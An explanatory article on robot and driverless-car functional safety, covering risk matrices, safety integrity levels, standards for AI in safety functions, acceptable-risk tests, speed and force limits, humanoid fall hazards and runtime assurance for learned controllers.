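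Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had the troublesome negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still put the infections in the right order. Some "medium" risks came out smaller than a "low" one only after the team added four artificial hazards. The team concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. This is a limited defence of matrices, because none of the twelve infections fell into the high-risk categories, and the "low" category alone covered a thousandfold range of risk.

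A better defence of ISO 26262's ratings is that, as Krisper describes them, the scales are logarithmic. He still objects to arithmetic on ranks, since "3" is only a label. But if each rank represents roughly ten times the one below, adding ranks is like multiplying the underlying quantities. The method is then sound but coarse, because each of the three factors can fall anywhere within a tenfold band, so two hazards with identical ratings can differ almost a thousandfold.

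Exposure is a particular problem for robots because its ranks are based on human drivers. According to Krisper, E2 means a few times a year for most drivers, and E3 means once a month or more for an average driver. Werling and colleagues give E2 to a lane partly blocked by a stopped vehicle, which a car meets about once in 50 hours. A private car driven for 400 hours a year meets it eight times, but a robotaxi running for 5,000 hours meets it 100 times. The robotaxi's exposure is therefore E3, which raises the level from B to C, although the risk per hour is the same. Analysts have a reason to argue for the lower rank in borderline cases, because Krisper estimates that going from D to C halves the development effort.

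A risk estimation tool's parameters and structure could also significantly change the estimate, according to *Machine Safety*, from Quebec's institute for occupational safety research (IRSST). IRSST's *Experimental analysis of tools used for estimating risk associated with industrial machines* applied 31 tools to the same 20 dangerous situations.

Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but values them for getting quick results in a workshop. Krisper would replace matrices with a simulation that combines ranges of real quantities. Little data exists for new robots, but a wide range at least shows the uncertainty that a single rank hides. Matrices seem good enough for separating bruises from crushed feet, and a calculation is worth the extra work for hazards near a boundary.

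### Dangerous failures per hour

Other standards attach failure rates to their levels. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, for machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. The last column below applies these ranges to 10,000 robots that each run for 5,000 hours a year.

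| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | a | 500 to 5,000 |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | b | 150 to 500 |
| 1 to 3 in a million | SIL 1 | c | 50 to 150 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | SIL 2 | d | 5 to 50 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | e | 0.5 to 5 |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | none | 0.05 to 0.5 |

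Suppose the function that stops the shelf carrier for people has 5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, which is SIL 2 or performance level d. A single robot would run for 400 years, on average, before the function failed. But the fleet runs for 50 million hours a year, so it would average 25 such failures a year (50,000,000 × 0.0000005).

A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way. If a person were in the way in one failure out of 50, the fleet would injure someone every two years on average. That proportion depends on the floor's layout and how crowded it is, which the integrity level doesn't describe.

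The level also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software. Werling and colleagues note that no statistical method for measuring software reliability is widely accepted. Standards therefore draw on experience from past projects and prescribe stricter development methods at higher levels.

### Why the numbers leave out wrong perception

The calculation of 25 failures a year works because hardware faults, such as a stuck relay or a broken cable, occur at random, and engineers can look up average failure rates for such parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the ISO and IEC report TR 5469, contrasts these faults with systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, manufacture or procedures.

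A perception model that fails to recognise workers in yellow vests has this second kind of problem. Every robot running the model shares the weakness, and the number of misses depends on how many workers wear the vests. If a warehouse company switched to yellow vests, its whole fleet could start missing people the same morning, even though all the hardware still met SIL 2.

Under ISO 26262, engineers should fix every systematic fault they find in ordinary software. Werling and colleagues argue that this approach does not work for perception. If a car must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, intensive testing will always find cases where it fails, however much engineers improve it. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often such failures happen and design the system to tolerate them.

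In BMW's simplified example of the blocked lane, a car that didn't react would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal, resulting in a death every 500 hours. To keep deaths in this scenario to one per billion hours, the car may fail to react only once in 2 million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million trials without a failure.

Werling and colleagues propose a car with a radar, a camera and a laser scanner that brakes if any two of them signal it to. In another of their examples, three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians. One sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching that estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100 times as much data.

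The saving shrinks if the sensors tend to fail together, like the scanner and camera trained on the same pictures, so the BMW team treats independent failures as a starting assumption that needs checking. If fog made two sensors fail at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a case.

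### Standards for learned components

The ISO specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a fault. Conventional software that prepares data for the AI system stays under ISO 26262.

Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. None of the three documents properly explains how to do this for a self-driving car. ISO/PAS 8800 also gives the same methods for every integrity level, from A to D.

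TR 5469 covers all industries. It notes that some functional safety standards forbid AI in safety functions, and offers a way to classify how engineers might use AI. On the shelf carrier, a learned model that decides when to stop for a person would be at usage level A1, and one that only checks the scanner for faults would be at A2. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have isolated it.

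The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I. For class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. For class III, no known methods can reduce the risk far enough, except at usage level D. Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III.

It can be hard to tell whether a model belongs at level C or level D. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe a learned model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. They put the model at level D because a separate, conventional system shuts everything down if the gas reaches a dangerous concentration. But the model is meant to let operators act early and avoid a shutdown. It therefore changes how often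 the shutdown system has to act, which is TR 5469's own example of level C.

The same question arises for many robots. If a learned controller drives the shelf carrier and an independent scanner stops it, the scanner has to intervene more often when the controller drives poorly. The controller therefore appears to be at level C. If it is also in class III, TR 5469 has no method for it, which would give a manufacturer a strong reason to argue for level D.

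TR 5469 is guidance, and its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and AI as a development tool. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues described TS 22440 as still under development and found no existing standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems.

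### Three tests of acceptable risk

Suppose the estimate is right and the fleet of shelf carriers will injure one worker every two years. Companies and regulators have several ways to decide whether that is acceptable.

British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This requirement is based on the premises that no useful machine is free of risk and that each further reduction costs something. A company must therefore keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that UL 4600, a standard for safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough), refers to ALARP.

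Suppose a second scanner costs €1,500 per robot, or €15 million for the fleet, and prevents nearly all of the five injuries expected over ten years. That is about €3 million per injury prevented. If the company values preventing an injury at €500,000, the scanner costs about six times its benefit, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is "gross" disproportion. ALARP by itself also sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous robot could pass if every remedy were expensive enough.

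A fixed tolerable rate sets that limit. Above it, a risk is considered unacceptable whatever the benefits. The choice of unit matters a lot, because a company can expand its fleet indefinitely under a limit per robot-hour, while a limit on injuries per year becomes harder to meet with every robot it adds. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that acceptance criteria for driverless cars come in several such forms, which makes it hard to compare a car's residual risk with them.

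Even when each hazard takes up only a small share of a risk limit, many hazards together can exceed it. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falling just in front of the car would severely injure or kill someone 6 times in 10 billion hours. They accept this risk without a countermeasure because it is a tiny share of the total they allow. But 250 hazards of that size would add up to the human rate in their example, so they also check the sum.

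That human rate is the basis of positive risk balance, the requirement that a robot cause less harm than the people it replaces. BMW's version is:

*k* × (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate)

The safety margin *k* is greater than 1. The system must pass separately for all injuries, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths, so preventing minor injuries cannot offset extra deaths. In the worked example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, a combined rate of 1.5 per 10 million hours. With *k* = 2, the system's combined rate would have to stay below 0.75 per 10 million hours.

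The test assumes that harm from human driving is an acceptable benchmark, and that people will judge harm from a machine in the same way. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) doubts the second assumption and expects people to demand significantly more safety from machines. The comparison also has to be fair. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends a benchmark rate from the robot's own operational design domain, since a car that drives only in motorway traffic jams should not get credit for avoiding the dangers of country roads. (The crash record of driverless cars raises the same problem.)

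### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

In a hypothetical region, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. Driverless cars would kill 50 people a year, 20 in cars and 30 on foot. Switching to driverless cars would therefore halve total deaths but increase pedestrian deaths by half.

The driverless cars pass the positive risk balance test with any *k* below 2. If there are 10 million pedestrians, the cars also stay within a fixed limit of ten deaths per million pedestrians a year, because the rate rises only from two per million to three. They might fail the ALARP test, but only if there is an affordable way to protect pedestrians better. The ALARP result would be the same if pedestrian deaths had fallen to 15 and the same remedy could prevent as many deaths. The cars do not fail any of these tests merely for moving risk from people in cars to people on foot.

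There are good reasons to object to a balance of risk that is positive only overall. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the risk a road user faces should depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they took it on voluntarily and consented to it. Pedestrians are more vulnerable than passengers, did not choose the driverless car and don't benefit from the ride. An obvious remedy is to require a positive balance for every group.

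Applied strictly, that rule would keep human drivers on the road and lead to 50 more deaths a year. It could also block almost any robot, because if regulators compare enough groups, one will show worse results by chance. The rule is more workable if regulators name the groups in advance and choose those for which they have a specific reason to expect a difference, such as cyclists, children and wheelchair users, whom a robot's sensors may detect less well.

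Regulators can also restrict where the cars drive. Suppose 40 of the 60 lives saved inside cars are on motorways, where there are almost no pedestrians. Allowing driverless cars only on motorways would reduce total deaths to 60, with no increase among pedestrians. That is ten more deaths than if driverless cars were allowed everywhere, but it still seems the better way to start, because the manufacturer can improve pedestrian detection in the meantime and pedestrians have not agreed to the extra risk.

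## Limiting a robot's speed, force and distance from people

Restricting driverless cars to motorways protects pedestrians even if the cars are poor at recognising them. Factories have long used similar constraints, which hold whatever the robot's software does. But each constraint reduces the useful work a robot can do, and the less restrictive ones depend on sensors to detect people.

### Fences, interlocks and stops

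A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach. Its gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate and prevents a restart until they close it. This protection doesn't rely on recognising people, so it works the same whether or not they wear yellow vests. It is weakest when somebody has to go inside, for example to clear a jam, because their safety then depends on the robot staying stopped.

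Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the halt, so the robot can resume work as soon as the person nearby leaves. During that halt, a separate safety controller has to check that the robot stays still and cut the power if it moves. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists "monitored standstill" among the new terms in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.

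### Keeping a moving robot away from people

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops so that it is standing still before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is:

person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake.

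- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot stops.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres while reacting.
- It covers another ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres while braking steadily.

The total is 0.89 metres before adding margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.

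The person's movement accounts for almost three-quarters of this distance. Negri's first constraint for Amazon's warehouse robot, to stay more than its braking distance from any person, doesn't include that movement. His speed limits compensate for some of the omission. With the same reaction time and deceleration as in the example, a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1.92 metres of separation, and Amazon's robot has to slow down when a person is 2 metres away. But a robot with a tall load probably has to brake more gently, and at half the deceleration it would need almost 3.5 metres.

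*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, gives 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, as the speed to assume when an installation doesn't measure how fast people are moving. If someone ran at the robot in the example at 4 m/s, it would need a separation of 1.85 metres, so if the distance were set for walking speed, a running child could hit the robot while it was still moving.

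The survey also works through the formula for a UR10e, a common factory arm, at its top speed of 5 m/s. The resulting distance is only 23.6 centimetres before the sensor's margins are added, which looks too short. The calculation assumes that the arm stops within 5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, but an arm braking steadily from 5 m/s would travel 25 centimetres in that time. It also includes only the arm's own reaction time of 4 milliseconds. A sensor that took 100 milliseconds to report a person would add 66 centimetres.

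Installations usually simplify all this into three zones, according to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). The robot runs at full speed when people are in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle one and stops when they enter the inner one. This would protect the worker who bends down in front of a waiting shelf carrier, because the carrier could not pull away while anyone was in the inner zone. The scanner would still have to detect the worker in that posture.

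### Limiting the force of a contact

In some jobs, people and robots work within arm's reach of each other, so a robot that always stopped 0.89 metres from a person could not do them. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit or press. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the permitted speed from a simple model of a collision.

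The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, *m*<sub>R</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub>, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*. The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the spring until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the energy in the spring is ½*μv*², where *μ* is the "reduced mass":

*μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

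A spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

In a hypothetical collision, a robot with an effective mass of 6 kg hits a body part with an effective mass of 3 kg, so the reduced mass is 2 kg. If the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre and the force limit is 300 newtons, the permitted speed is 300 / √100,000, or about 0.95 m/s. If the body part is trapped against a table, it can't recoil and behaves as if it were infinitely heavy. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 6 kg, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.55 m/s.

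Zanella and colleagues applied the model to a Franka Emika Panda, a light arm, using the ISO limits for each part of the body. For contacts in which a body part might be trapped, they also used ISO's lower force limits for sustained pressure, which are half as high for the hand and chest. ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load, which for the Panda without a tool is 5.5 kg. The true figure varies with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Their percentages translate into these speeds:

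| Body part | Free to recoil, mass calculated for each posture | Free to recoil, ISO mass | Possibly trapped, ISO mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 2.21 m/s | 1.99 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 0.88 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The speed limit is higher for the hand than for the chest when both are free to move, because the robot easily knocks a hand aside. The hand's effective mass, inferred from the figures, is about 0.6 kg, which gives a reduced mass of 5.5 × 0.6 / 6.1, or 0.54 kg. For the chest, the reduced mass is about 5 kg. The permitted speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the reduced mass, so this difference alone would let the robot approach a hand three times as fast as a chest. The chest's greater tolerance reduces that ratio to a little over two. A trapped hand loses this advantage and requires a lower robot speed than the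 chest does.

ISO's method handles trapped hands badly. It lowers the force limit for sustained contact but, as Zanella and colleagues point out, still calculates the speed as if the body part could recoil. For the hand, this would permit about 1 m/s instead of 0.31 m/s, and the model predicts that the higher speed would produce more than three times the force limit. The error is small for the chest, which hardly recoils anyway, and largest for the neck, hands and arms. A hand could plausibly be trapped between a robot and a workbench.

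### How good the force limits are

The limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Because tissue tolerates more force for a short time, ISO doubled these values for contacts of under half a second, except on the skull and face.

Using pain as the limit is cautious, since pain usually starts well before injury. Researchers have tried to set limits from injury data instead, but the data come mostly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Because these sources provide little information about bruises and other mild injuries, pain is the better basis for limits in a factory.

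The evidence is still thin. The tests pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults, so they don't represent children or frail people, or what happens when a robot hits someone. According to the ISO specification, the data are limited and the values may change. Zanella and colleagues cite later experiments that measured pain during real impacts and reported how much it varied between people, but they found little guidance on prolonged contact. For example, a robot that holds a patient up for an X-ray could strain a muscle without exceeding a limit designed for collisions.

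According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the new ISO 10218 also included a simpler rule that treated any contact as safe if the robot was moving at less than 0.25 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where even the highest limit for the face is 0.22 m/s, and a heavier arm would have a lower limit.

A robot's permitted speed depends as much on what it is holding as on the robot itself. Pressure is force divided by area, so if the pressure limit determines the permitted speed, halving the contact area halves that speed. A rounded arm that is safe on its own may have to slow to a tenth of its speed when it picks up a screwdriver.

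Engineers can also enforce the limit as an energy budget. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses a "virtual energy tank", which tracks how much energy the controller may still put into the robot's movement. When little energy remains, a filter changes the controller's commands, so the budget can limit any controller, including a learned one. The budget has to be small, because a robot with a large one can release a dangerous amount of energy all at once.

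### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

The separation and force rules first appeared together in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, and were added to the main standard, ISO 10218, in its 2025 edition. Zanella and colleagues found that the force-limiting method was unchanged, so its problem with trapped hands remains.

More usefully, ISO no longer calls a robot "collaborative" in itself. It uses the word only for an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job with a particular tool. The screwdriver example shows why this is sensible. Under the old wording, a buyer could easily assume that a "collaborative robot" was safe whatever it was holding.

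The new edition also has separate requirements for very weak robots. IBF Solutions says that Class I robots, which pose no significant hazard, usually need only performance level b for their safety functions. That level permits up to ten times as many dangerous failures per hour as level d. The failures matter less if the motors can't push hard enough to hurt anyone. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the standard now specifies a test of a Class I robot's maximum force. Most industrial robots are in Class II and must meet the stricter requirements.

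Hartmann and colleagues also describe new requirements on cybersecurity and foreseeable misuse, and more detailed exclusions. The standard does not cover robots for homes, robots that interact with the public or applications on mobile platforms, which include most of the robots that now move among people.

### How much work the limits cost

If a robot can't detect which part of a person it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for a collision with the face. If the limit also has to allow for trapping and uses ISO's estimate of the robot's mass, the Panda robot arm can move at no more than 0.10 m/s, or one metre in ten seconds. With good information about the person, the posture and the surroundings, it could move towards a chest at 1.55 m/s, covering a metre in about two-thirds of a second. Zanella and colleagues say that most industrial installations don't have the sensors for this, partly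 because the technology is immature and partly because smaller firms prefer simple, cheap systems.

Separation monitoring interrupts a robot only briefly when people just walk past. Someone crossing the middle of a stop zone with a 0.89-metre radius at 1.6 m/s is inside it for about 1.1 seconds, so fifty crossings a shift would stop the robot for about a minute, plus the time it needs to slow down and restart. But a worker who stands at a bench beside the robot would keep it stopped all day. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that use separation monitoring while people are far away and force limiting when they come close. The robot then moves slowly only when contact is possible. This arrangement seems best where the sensors are good enough.

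Fences take up floor space. Daniel Diez, the chief business officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a customer can't put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" set of walls. Diez has a product to sell, but if he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

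### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Most machines are safe when they are still and without power. A robot arm's brakes lock when the power goes off, and a wheeled robot stays where it is. A robot on two legs needs power and working software to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts power can cause an accident by making it fall.

A humanoid robot can do more harm by falling on someone than by walking into them. A 70 kg humanoid walking at 1 m/s has 35 joules of kinetic energy, but if its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 600 joules. A falling robot can also hit anyone closer than its own height. For a robot 1.75 metres tall, the 0.89 metres from the separation formula is only about half the distance needed.

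Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of its Digit robot that had an external safety controller and fell over when communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before losing power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety functions met performance level d. Agility still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

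A category 1 stop helps only if the robot can still balance while it stops. If the fault is in the balance software, a leg motor or the battery, a controlled stop may be impossible, and even a very reliable safety controller may have no safe state to put the robot in.

Sitting down is a better safe state than standing, because a seated robot can lose power without falling far, but it takes time to reach. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 2 seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 3.4 metres before it is seated. The robot therefore has to start early, which it can't do when someone steps round a blind corner a metre away. Standing still and balancing may then be the best it can do. Whether sitting is safe also depends on where the robot is, because a robot seated in an aisle can trip people or block a fire exit.

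### Standards for balancing and service robots

No existing standard properly covers balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for a new one, as summarised by the British manufacturing technology trade association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

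By June 2026 the new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee draft stage, in which ISO consults the committee's members on the text. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 and should take three years, so publication is some way off. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines the scope as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard applies only to workplaces where public access is excluded or restricted, and leaves the robots' integration into particular applications to a second part.

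The revision of ISO 13482 is further along. By June 2026, a final draft to replace the 2014 edition was awaiting formal approval. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers robots in both personal and commercial use and accounts for physical contact with people. A humanoid could therefore come under one standard in a warehouse and another in a home.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety from 2021 to 2025. Most were about physical safety, and researchers were slow to adopt the main safety standards.

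### Digit 5

On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics announced its latest humanoid, Digit 5, which can lift about 50 pounds (23 kg) (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). "Cooperatively safe" means that the robot can share a floor with people at a safe distance without barriers. Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to look for people, and is meant to move out of the way, stop or sit down when they come near. It also signals with lights and sounds before it moves.

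The public evidence that this works is a promotional video. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a scene where a person comes round a corner and Digit 5 drops to its knees. The video shows that the robot responded this way at least once, in a setting the company chose. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues more generally that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about the rare, messy situations that determine whether a robot is safe.

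The remaining evidence comes from the company itself. Before Agility introduced the robot, its chief executive said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company had solved the problem of cooperative safety. *Built for the Real World* explains the design but contains no detection rates, stopping distances or test results. On 11 November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described Digit 5 as in development.

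Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. This is evidence that Digit can do useful work, but earlier models did that work behind barriers, so it is almost no evidence that Digit can safely share a floor with people. Even without barriers, 65,000 hours would be too few to show that Digit meets performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If no dangerous failures occurred in that time, it would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once in 22,000 hours.

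A barrier protects people from the fenced models even if the cameras miss them. Digit 5 has no barrier, so its decision to stop or sit depends on AI that detects people. This makes the AI part of the safety function, which is usage level A1 in TR 5469.

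## Supervising learned controllers while the robot runs

If a learned model decides when a robot stops for people, engineers have to show that the model is reliable enough, and existing standards offer no settled way to do that. Engineers can instead use runtime assurance, which lets the learned controller run the robot only while a simpler component, which they can check thoroughly, could still bring the robot to a safe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit what the learned controller may do without having to verify the controller.

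The main controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before a system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce the method. Auto GCAS only had to detect that the plane was about to hit the ground, whatever the reason for the dive.

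### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, Simplex, in the late 1990s. It has a main controller, a backup controller that might do nothing except brake, and a switching rule that determines which of them drives the motors. The rule repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller outputs a command, such as "continue at 2 m/s".
2. The switching rule calculates where the robot would be one step later if it carried out the command.
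3. The rule checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose the shelf carrier is heading for a parked truck at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and runs this check ten times a second. It needs 2 metres to stop. At 2.3 metres from the truck, the command to continue passes, because a tenth of a second later the robot will be 2.1 metres away and can still stop. At 2.1 metres, the same command would take it to 1.9 metres, so the backup takes over and brakes, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the truck.

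Engineers must prove that, from every state the rule accepts, the backup can prevent a collision and bring the robot to a condition where it can stay, such as standing still. They must also prove that the backup takes over early enough. If it took over only once the robot was less than 2 metres from the truck, it would start braking at 1.9 metres and the robot would hit the truck at about 0.45 m/s. They must also prove that the main controller can reach the motors only through this switch.

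The proof also depends on an accurate description of the machine. If worn brakes gave only 0.9 m/s², the robot in the example would hit the truck even though the rule worked correctly, so designers add a buffer. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on a physical rig exposed the hardware's limits.

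Designers also choose when to return control to the main controller. If it resumes as soon as the robot is safe again, the robot may alternate rapidly between driving and braking. A "latched" design waits for a further condition, such as two seconds with nobody nearby. That would help prevent one of the unsafe actions in Amazon's hazard analysis, in which the robot sets off again while a person is still 0.8 metres away.

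Simplex is attractive because engineers can retrain or replace the main controller without repeating the proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a properly built check limits the chance of a violation to the same figure for any main controller, even a malicious one. But this is a worst-case limit, and the actual risk still depends on how often the backup has to take over. If the backup fails once in 10,000 takeovers, a controller that needs one takeover an hour leads to a failure every 10,000 hours on average, while one that needs 100 an hour leads to a failure every 100 hours. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see runtime assurance as extra protection, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

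Wan and colleagues also identify a common mistake in building the check. Many learned planners propose another action when the check refuses one, which gives an imperfect check more chances to accept a dangerous action. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten dangerous proposals and 92% after fifty. The remedy is to calculate the whole set of safe actions from the robot's situation and accept only proposals in that set, so that repeated attempts don't make a dangerous action more likely to get through.

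A cautious backup controller restricts the main controller more than necessary. To avoid this, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot several backup controllers and switched between them according to the situation, as described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The robot stayed safe when the team injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

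### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. A control barrier function can intervene earlier and more gently. The designer defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and limits how fast the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The condition allows a large margin to shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the proof that a robot which starts with a positive margin and always obeys the condition never crosses the boundary. If a measurement error puts the robot slightly across, the condition forces it back.

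Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. The margin *h* is the distance minus 0.5 metres, and it shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. The table uses *α* = 0.5 per second. For comparison, the last column gives the highest speed from which the robot could stop in time by braking at 1 m/s², ignoring its reaction time.

| Distance to the person | Margin | Speed limit from the barrier function | Speed limit from braking alone |
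|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 4.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A filter enforces the limit by changing the learned controller's command as little as possible. If the controller outputs 1.5 m/s when the robot is 2.5 metres from the person, the filter reduces the command to 1.0 m/s. A robot that can steer might instead keep its speed and curve away.

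The brakes limit how large *α* can be. A robot that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at *αv*, which at 2 m/s is 1 m/s², the most these brakes can deliver. With *α* = 1 it would need 2 m/s², and the guarantee would fail.

A moving person makes the condition much harder to meet. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes *v* ≤ 0.5*h* − 1.6. The robot must have stopped by the time the person is 3.7 metres away, and must back away if they come closer, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The separation formula for factory robots is less strict, since it only requires the robot to be stationary by the time the person reaches it.

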